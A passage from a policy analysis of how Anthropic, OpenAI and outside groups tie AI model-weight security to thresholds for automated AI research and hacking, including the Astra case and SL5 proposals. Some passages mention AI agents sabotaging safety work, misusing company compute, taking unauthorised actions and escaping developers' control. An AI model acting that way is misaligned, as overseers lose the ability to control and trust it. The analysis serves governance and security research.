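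Anthropic illustrates the doubling with hypothetical numbers. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. At twice the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. For the version 2.2 threshold, Anthropic roughly estimated that the normal yearly gain between 2018 and 2024 was 35-fold, the product of 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training run. Two years of such gains come to about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

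The 81-fold example would require automated research to more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. If computing power still grows only threefold that year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. By Greenblatt's formula, each researcher would have to get more than seven times as much done to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. With the same growth in computing power, Kwa's estimate that AI made progress at Anthropic 1.8 times as fast would raise the overall pace only 1.4-fold.

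Version 3.0 had worded the threshold more loosely, as a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, the fourfold gain its staff reported in March would already have met the threshold. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of AI progress as a whole.

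### A test for compounding

Because the second trigger requires the trend to point to further acceleration, it tests whether gains compound, which a one-off doubling would not show. Anthropic confirms this in its change log, where it says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

In the growth model, the test excludes some cases in which a thief would still gain. If r is exactly 1, progress settles at a higher but constant pace, which would fail the test, but the thief's gain still compounds.

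At r = 0.8, progress jumps and then slows. If a new model multiplies a developer's research labour by five, the developer's software improves 15-fold in the first year and 6-fold in the second, compared with 2.5-fold and 2.2-fold without the model. In the first year, Anthropic might well count this as dramatic acceleration, because the slowdown would not be visible until the second. By then, a thief with the same model would have the 16-fold gain calculated earlier.

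In version 3.4 Anthropic also settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. If a chip shortage would halve the pace of progress and AI brings it back to normal, Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, since the two effects might go on cancelling out. That makes sense for predicting an explosion in capabilities. But to decide how well to protect the weights, Anthropic should compare progress with and without the AI, because a thief facing the same shortage would progress twice as fast with the stolen model as without it.

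The first trigger covers some of these cases, because a model that can replace the whole research staff meets it whether or not progress is accelerating. It also allows for higher costs than Google's threshold does. But, as with Google's threshold, a model that does nearly all of the research very cheaply could still fall short, and it would meet neither of Anthropic's triggers if overall progress holds steady.

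### Whether the trigger comes too late

Security against states may take years to build. If a developer starts a two-year security project on the day the pace of AI progress doubles, AI will advance by four years' worth of progress at the old pace before the project ends. It will advance further if progress keeps accelerating, which is an assumption built into the trigger.

The AI 2027 scenario suggests how little time there could be to secure a model that speeds up AI research. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from computing power, as in Anthropic's example, so Agent-2 doubles the overall pace by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals Agent-2 a month later, before OpenBrain has reached SL4.

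The wording gives Anthropic some room to act sooner. It can declare the threshold crossed because it expects a doubling, and it doesn't have to replace any staff before judging that models could. But such forecasts are easy to dispute, particularly when acting on them is expensive. Waiting for measurements would take longer, because a single model above the trend, such as Mythos Preview, may be a one-off.

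Anthropic previously aimed, under version 2.2 of its policy, to have ASL-3 security, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Models would reach that ability well before either research threshold. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added any for automated research. A developer that wanted SL4 in place in time would need to start work on it at such an earlier threshold.

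### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

For each threshold, the current policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The entries for automated research differ most on theft:

| Danger | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by outsiders | A strong argument that no users, even ones backed by leading states, become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; probably SL4 | Finish research projects on "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers" |
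| Misuse by insiders | Controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour |
| Models with dangerous goals | Strong evidence that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own | Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including study of its internal workings |

Anthropic also plans to publish the results, subject to review by at least one independent expert. It broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

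Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, records that the company had selected and begun two of these "moonshot" security research projects by 2 April 2026. This partly answers the worry about timing, because the work did not wait for the trigger. But a research project can be finished without making anything more secure, for example by showing that an idea doesn't work. The goals are also not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to meet it. Anthropic does meet some of its goals. According to its *Previous goals*, it completed one in October 2026, about three months early, but that goal was to test safeguards against people who trick a model into giving dangerous answers, which does little to stop theft.

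Anthropic's recommendation to the industry refers to SL4, but the level it calls for depends on the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Parties inside the regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If every leading cyber power joined, developers would only have to keep out weaker states and criminals, and something less than SL4 might be enough. If one stayed outside, SL4 would probably be too low, because that state would have good reason to make the theft a top priority, and stopping it would take SL5. At SL4, it would be difficult to make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states gain nothing from theft.

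The exemption for members of a regime makes sense if the concern is accidents and misuse, because a thief who follows the same safety rules adds less danger. It makes less sense if the concern is the balance of power, which is part of Anthropic's definition of the threshold. A country could follow every safety rule and still steal a model to get ahead of its rivals.

### Novel weapons get the same recommendation

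Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team with access to the model could design and use a weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19 without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred of the world's leading specialists. Such a team might be a programme with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes.

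This counts against treating AI research as uniquely critical. If models can design novel weapons before they can automate research, developers should already have SL4 by the time models reach the research threshold, so crossing it would not raise the recommended level. Stealing the weapons model would not give the thief a compounding gain, but the thief could cause a catastrophe with a single copy.

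Google's ranking looks different partly because its framework has no separate threshold for novel weapons, only one for helping people with low to medium resources. Anthropic is similarly lenient about weapons that already exist, asking only for precautions against opportunistic theft. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's second threshold could steal a model itself or pay someone who can.

Anthropic still has reasons to treat automated research as the greater danger. Its recommendation for automated research explicitly covers teams backed by leading states and employees with the highest level of access, and it expects such research to quickly lead to the other threats. Anthropic's own plans include the research into unprecedented security only under automated research. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and advice to policymakers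 on detecting such threats. The older policy reflected this ranking in the security level, by leaving room for more than ASL-4.

### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

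The argument applies better to pausing than to building security. A pause gives rivals time to catch up. Better security costs money and slows researchers down, but a company that starts early enough may never need to pause. The old policy required a pause only if the security was not ready in time.

Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt governments to act. Third, the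 higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Its evidence for the third reason is RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. But SL5 is a level above what Anthropic now recommends. The old policy required protection against states without specifying whether this meant their standard operations or their top-priority ones. If it meant standard operations, RAND's judgement does not show that one company couldn't have met the requirement.

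### Whether Anthropic weakened a commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from an AI governance research organisation, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new version as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. A copy of the post on the forum LessWrong includes the complaint that the commitments do not match the risks of powerful AI, especially those from automated research.

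*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change published the same day, argues that the commitment was never absolute. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. It still expects some people to be upset that Anthropic is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". The author stresses that these are personal views.

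A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

But the new version reverses the default. Previously the commitment applied unless a competitor's behaviour released Anthropic from it. Now a commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors:

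| Situation when Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or soon will | What version 3.4 commits it to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk | Delay as needed to match or exceed their protection |
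| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row may be the most common case. Companies can keep their best research models secret, so Anthropic has difficulty getting clear evidence of what others are about to build. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to the company.

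The commitment in the first row can also expire before the security is finished. If SL4 takes 18 months to build and Anthropic's lead lasts six, Anthropic can resume development with a third of the security work done. A theft could even end the commitment, because a rival that stole the weights would have the same model and Anthropic would no longer be in the lead.

The new policy relies less on firm rules and more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models and whether its safeguards meet its own recommendations to the industry. These reports can embarrass the company into improving. thezvi doubted them at first but admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was wrong, since the August 2026 edition revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

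Disclosure is less useful for weight security than for most other safeguards, because a detailed account of the defences would also help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its public list of goals. Outside reviewers can see nearly everything, but the policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold. The same threshold determines when Anthropic's commitments about competitors apply. If a model is found to have passed it late, these safeguards will all be late too, unless Anthropic or the trust that helps oversee it asks for a review sooner.

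## OpenAI's framework and the cyber threshold crossed first

Google and Anthropic both make their strongest security recommendations for models that automate research. But OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 because tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, could break into well-protected computer systems by itself. Hacking ability arrived before full automation of research, and it also helps thieves, so it might be a better trigger for the strongest protection.

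### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", its term for AI that speeds up AI research. Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Critical threshold is unrelated to the critical threshold defined earlier.

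| Danger | What a model at High can do | What a model at Critical can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help a novice create a known threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer or produce a biological one without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
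| Self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automate AI research |

A model can meet the last definition by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It can also meet it by causing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator.

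OpenAI requires the same security for any model that reaches the High level, whichever danger put it there. It lists practices such as layered defences, multifactor login, minimal access for each employee, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, but doesn't specify which attackers these should stop. The list doesn't include the two SL4 measures from RAND's scale mentioned earlier, which are hardware limits on how fast data can leave and processors that shield weights in use.

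The framework sets no security standard for Critical abilities. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, noted that the response to Critical abilities was still missing.

Unlike Google, OpenAI does not rank automated research above other dangers. Reaching High in research would not lead to stronger security if a model had already reached High in another area, as one did in hacking in February 2026. OpenAI says it secures models at High in research because it wants to have made significant progress by then on the larger investments that Critical will require. It warns that at Critical, AI could advance faster than the company can oversee, and that the company could lose control of the system, but it doesn't discuss what a thief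 could do with the model.

The lagging indicator would also come late for security. To meet it, a step in AI progress that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm the new pace, AI would advance in that time as much as it would have in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI's definition is also unclear about how much of the speed-up must come from AI. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling computing power each year for two years makes research 2.7 times as fast with no help from AI. AI would then have to contribute a factor of less than 2 to reach 5 overall, about what Kwa estimated for Anthropic. Ideas tend to get harder to find, which this calculation ignores, so the true requirement is higher. The word "causing" in the definition suggests that AI must account for the whole factor of 5, which is much further away.

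The framework is stricter than Google's in two respects. It covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, so keeping a research model unreleased does not exempt it from assessment. It also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a careless competitor only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

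### A revision still in progress

This version dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, and it classified its first model as Critical under the April 2025 version.

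The revision seems to be moving away from fixed thresholds for finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in September that frameworks of this kind had focused mainly on deployment and now had to shift their attention to development. OpenAI has begun writing safety cases, structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, before large training runs. It says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that it is still working on a framework to codify these practices.

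A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It classifies self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk, which again omits the risk that someone steals a model capable of it. It lists protections for the weights of unreleased models, including encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, but does not make them stricter as models become more capable.

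### What happened with Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and better protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

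Other pauses had a different cause. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, attributes the urgency to the incident, to Astra's hacking ability and to "rapid progress in our internal research". Research ability therefore played some part, but OpenAI did not announce that Astra had crossed a research threshold.

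OpenAI reported that the measures brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. The large run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached Critical. Experts had found that it could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model that month, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers, as Critical.

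Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. It did not halt all development of Astra. But the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable controls, and OpenAI can argue that it specified them on 7 August. We can't check that argument properly, because OpenAI described the controls only in outline and the framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with.

In September OpenAI named two routes to severe harm that the new controls were meant to prevent: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It did not name theft of the weights. Apart from the extra encryption and protection of the weights, most of the controls serve to contain the model. Astra is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that hacking ability leads developers to adopt strong protection against theft.

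Containing a model also gives some protection against theft, since it is harder to smuggle a large file out of a network that the model can't get out of. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should take place with no live internet access and that the company cuts its whole training cluster off from the internet. This resembles the isolated storage that RAND requires at SL5, but it covers a model only during training. Employees and customers later use copies on other machines, and isolation does little against an employee who is allowed to handle the weights.

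### Three candidates for the critical threshold

The ability to help make biological weapons could do the most harm through a single use. OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. Although the disease would spread, the stolen model would get no better at designing diseases.

A stolen hacking model is most useful while it is new, because it depends on unfixed flaws and defenders can use similar models to find them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. It also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Firefox fixes have begun to appear, and OpenAI sent Linux's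 maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A thief who stole the model a year later would find many of these flaws fixed. Fixes offer less protection for old equipment that rarely gets updates, or if the thief uses the model to break into systems at once and stays hidden.

Only the theft of a research-automating model could cause harm that keeps growing through the thief's own work. But if the returns parameter r is well below 1, a single biological attack could easily do more harm.

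The three also differ in what else could limit the harm. OpenAI sees few safeguards in society against a new biological agent, although an attacker normally still needs a laboratory, materials and skilled people. Defenders can respond to cyberattacks by patching software. A thief with an automated researcher needs processors, data and some good staff, which stops most criminals but not a large state. Once the model is running in that state's data centres, nobody outside can apply a comparable fix.

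Hacking is the easiest of the three to measure, because testers can see whether an attack worked. OpenAI needed a few days of tests to decide that Astra might be at Critical, and less than four weeks more to confirm it. Even so, Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test, and OpenAI had to build another from 20 recently disclosed flaws because the model might have seen the answers to the first in training.

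For biology, OpenAI can test a model's knowledge of each stage of making a weapon, but nobody can safely test whether the model would help to cause an epidemic. Anthropic's laboratory trials gave unclear results. Research ability is even harder to test, because there is no agreed test for a superhuman research scientist and the lagging indicator takes months to observe. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration", even though its framework requires that the ability behind a danger be measurable.

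OpenAI's latest proposal would avoid this problem by measuring something more general. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI suggests basing capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower value is better. It is quick to calculate and falls gradually, so it could give earlier warning than any test of research. But someone would first have to work out which value corresponds to automated research, and OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, rather than on theft.

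### Whether hacking ability should come first

The case for tying the strongest protection to hacking ability is that a model that can hack makes every other theft easier. A criminal group with a model like Astra, free of its safeguards, might manage a break-in that previously only a state could. This weakens the argument that biological models need only moderate security because the people who would misuse them lack the skill to steal them, since a terrorist group could use a hacking model to steal a biological one.

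But hacking ability affects the value of security by changing the chance of a theft, while research ability changes the harm a theft does. In the earlier invented example, moving from SL3 to SL5 cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, which was worth 0.4 units when the theft did one unit of harm. If hacking models raise those chances to 90 and 30 per cent, the move is worth 0.6 units. If research ability instead makes the theft ten times as harmful, the move is worth 4 units, and with both changes it is worth 6.

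Hacking ability could not have raised the value above 1 unit in this example, because security can't lower a probability by more than 100 percentage points. The harm has no such limit, but hacking ability can still matter more where theft used to be unlikely. If the same move would have cut a criminal group's chance of success from 5 to 1 per cent, and hacking models raise those chances to 50 and 10 per cent, the move's value rises tenfold. The value could also fall to 0.15 units if attackers became so good that even SL5 only cut their chance of success from 95 to 80 per cent.

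Protecting Astra's own weights does little about this in the long run. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, the gap Epoch AI measured, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as Astra by about spring 2027. Developers therefore need to prepare for better-equipped thieves even if their own models are good only at research.

A stolen hacking model could also start a loop in which each theft makes the next one easier. If the first stolen model raises the chance of each later theft from 30 to 60 per cent, the chance of stealing four generations in a row rises from under 1 per cent to more than 6 per cent. This loop is weaker than one driven by research, because a thief with an automated researcher no longer needs access to the owner's systems. A thief that relies on hacking can never get ahead of the latest model it has stolen, and the owner can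 use newer models for defence. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work.

Google, on the other hand, argues that research ability leads to all the other dangerous abilities. That argument is strongest if research ability comes first, but OpenAI's Astra reached Critical in hacking before the company announced full automation of research. If a model that automates research can already hack at Astra's level, whoever steals it gets that ability immediately, without having to develop it. The case for treating research as special then rests on abilities that models don't already have. How far a thief could get beyond existing abilities depends on r, so hacking coming first makes the argument depend more on large gains from the thief's own research.

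It also matters whether the developer sells the model. Customers can already use Astra for research, but OpenAI restricts its hacking ability, and in the company's tests Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help. A thief who stole the weights could remove these restrictions, so hacking is probably the stronger reason to steal Astra. A thief who stole a research model that its owner keeps secret would also gain the research ability, and the harm from that could keep growing.

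Research ability is therefore the better choice for the critical threshold, provided that r is high enough for a thief to build something much better than what it stole. Hacking ability is more useful as a signal to start work on security. It is easier to measure, it has already arrived, and thieves will be able to use it against a research-automating model as soon as that model exists. A developer that took Astra as its signal would still need to design its security to resist theft by states, which OpenAI's public account of its new controls hardly mentions.

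## Proposals for state-proof security and the time it takes to build

Google and Anthropic recommend roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research, while OpenAI does not specify a level in its framework. Two proposals from outside the companies would have developers ready for the strongest attackers by the time AI can greatly speed up AI research. The time needed to build such protection then matters as much as its strength.

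### A threshold defined by what a thief could do

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report what 20 experts broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. Several of the authors work at Chinese universities and research institutes, which is notable because discussions of weight theft usually cast China as the thief. They propose two thresholds:

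| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Going without AI agents would cost a laboratory more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers | AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help |
| Possible indicators | How much code agents write; whether they can do tasks that take people weeks; how useful staff find them | The same, plus the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help staff, and progress on tests of dangerous abilities |
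| What developers should have by then | A thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tested; tools that catch agents misusing computing power | Rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to their home government; security that stops both people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software |

A laboratory crosses Threshold One roughly when AI more than doubles what its researchers get done. Losing AI would then reduce output by more than half, a larger drop than losing half the staff would cause. Kwa's estimate of an increase of about 2.5 times implies that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the second quarter of 2026. The recommendations at this threshold deal mainly with AI agents that sabotage safety work or use the company's processors for their own ends, so crossing it does not call for protection against states.

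Threshold Two does. Clymer and colleagues spell out each part of its definition:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little computing power" is less than 100 times what leading developers use for training.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

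This threshold suits the problem of theft better than the companies' own, because it describes what someone could do with the software instead of how fast its owner is progressing. It also covers gains that don't compound, if they are large enough within a year.

The definition allows a lot of computing power, though. A hundred times the reported cost of training GPT-4 would be nearly $8 billion, and later models cost more. Someone who stole a model at this threshold would still need data centres, even without a research workforce. The requirement about people may also be too strict for a state. A state that employs hundreds of competent researchers could reach the same capabilities with a model that needs far more help, so theft by a state could become catastrophic before a model meets the definition.

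Clymer and colleagues want security that can withstand "highly well-resourced cyberattacks and insider threats". They refer to RAND's 2024 work without choosing one of its security levels, but their description fits SL4 or SL5. They concede that the spread of a model can also do good, by strengthening defences or preventing a concentration of power, but at this threshold they advise caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

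They are highly uncertain whether any model will ever cross Threshold Two, and they propose no metric for it. A developer can notice when its models stop improving by themselves, but while they are still improving, it may not be able to tell whether the trend will last. They therefore describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also say that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, and that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort.

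### What "state-proof" means

Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for the pace of AI progress Kwa used, made the other proposal in a comment on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong post written in reaction to OpenAI's model o3. The post sets out a plan of safety research for the time when AI makes AI research ten times as fast. Greenblatt replied that the plan neglected security. He argued that by then a developer needs "state proof security (SL5)" for its weights. He said that soon afterwards it needs equally strong protection for its algorithmic secrets, and against intruders who run the model on the developer's own processors, for instance to design weapons.

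Greenblatt points out that "ten times" can refer to the pace of software progress or to the research labour that goes into it. By his formula, ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would take about 66 times the labour. He accepts that if "ten times" refers to labour, and other factors mostly limit progress, state-proof security might not be the most important thing, but he would still want SL5.

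Another commenter, who used to work in formal security, objected that state-proof security does not exist. Greenblatt replied that he meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft of the weights for two years, even if stealing them were among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. He based the attacker on RAND's description of a top-priority operation, in which about 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. The commenter had first imagined a goal as important to China as the survival of its state, and agreed that RAND's attacker was weaker, but still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use from such an attacker for two years.

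Greenblatt clarifies in his answer that the term requires a certain probability of success, not perfection. Whether anyone can achieve that probability remains unclear. Neither side gave evidence for its estimate, and RAND's experts were similarly divided about SL5.

Even if developers met the definition, the remaining risk would be considerable. If three companies had equally good models and China directed one of its three priority operations at each, it would have a 27 to 49 per cent chance of stealing at least one model within two years, assuming the attempts were independent. Greenblatt expects that developers would soon need something stronger than SL5, because a state might make an unprecedented effort.

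### What has to start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what building SL5 would involve. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 engineers and specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies take part in the group's technical work. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

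Like Greenblatt, the task force has automated research in mind, and it calls a laboratory approaching full automation a "primary use case for SL5". It reasons that by this stage a leading model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for customer revenue, and that states would have strong incentives to steal it.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore covers only measures that take a long time to put in place. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls in ten categories taken from a catalogue of security controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

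In the proposed design, a company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. "Weight enclaves" inside this network hold the models' weights and run only software that the company has tested and signed. AI-written experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

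The slowest parts of this design involve other organisations or physical construction:

| Measure | What it involves | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings | Rooms modelled on those for handling American intelligence secrets, with no wireless devices and with shielding against radio signals | Builders have to include most of the shielding from the start |
| Secure AI chips | Chips that keep the weights encrypted outside the chip, shut out the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering | Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacturing begins |
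| Vetted staff | Five levels of clearance; at least two people with the highest clearance present in secure areas at all times | Companies cannot carry out government-style background checks by themselves |
| Trusted suppliers | Inspection of components for tampering and counterfeits, and security rules that also bind the suppliers' own suppliers | The supply chain is long, and some parts have few alternative makers |

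Chips are the clearest example of security work that a developer can't speed up just by paying more. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the required isolation, and the makers of commercial chips don't plan for physical attacks. A laboratory that needs different features has to ask for them while the maker is still planning the next generation. The standard's list of *Open Questions* includes whether suitable chips will be available in time. *AI Security Priorities*, which calls protection from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, also argues for building the protection into hardware.

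Money alone may not solve two other problems. Attackers can hide harmful instructions or misleading examples in data that a laboratory brings in from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably detect this when the attacker is sophisticated. They also doubt that private vetting is thorough enough to stop a state from recruiting a company's staff. Adequate vetting may require classified contracts, information from intelligence agencies or new legislation.

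SL3 is much quicker to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue and covers 31 of the most feasible attack routes. RAND designed the controls for laboratories to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. The SL5 list is shorter only because it leaves out everything a laboratory could add later. A complete SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

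A developer could therefore put off work on SL3 until about a year before needing it, but has to start on SL5 much earlier. Most published estimates cover SL3 and SL5, not SL4. But SL4 also requires processors that shield the weights while they are in use, so even a developer aiming only for SL4 depends on chip makers and has to start early.

### Costs and the present state of security

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He expects nobody will build them without support from the American government, and proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would help keep spies out, and government teams would stage attacks every three months to test the defences.

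Tens of billions of dollars is a large sum for one company but a smaller one relative to the whole industry's spending. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, puts data-centre operators' planned spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI. It warns that the centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Each year of delay therefore adds data centres that may need expensive changes later.

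A one-year delay also costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*. This estimate covers delays from any cause, such as slow permits. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site that shut down for a year to add security would lose more than $5 billion, on top of the cost of the work.

Part of SL5 may be closer than these figures suggest. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 data centres for running trained models, a marked change from RAND's judgement in 2024. The proposed centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

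An automated researcher needs more freedom than that, because it has to write and run new programs and eventually train a successor. But a laboratory could move a model into such a centre if it discovered after training that the weights were too dangerous to keep on ordinary servers. Nevo suggests using government prototypes for such emergencies. The model would be much less useful for research while it was there, but the laboratory would not have to delete it.

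Laboratories are far from state-proof security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places most of them at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Lisa Thiergart, whom IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists as the task force's senior director, has said in a talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though she expects this to become rarer. Outsiders can't verify such assessments because laboratories keep the details of their defences secret. The assessments may also be out of date for companies that have since tightened their security, as OpenAI has.

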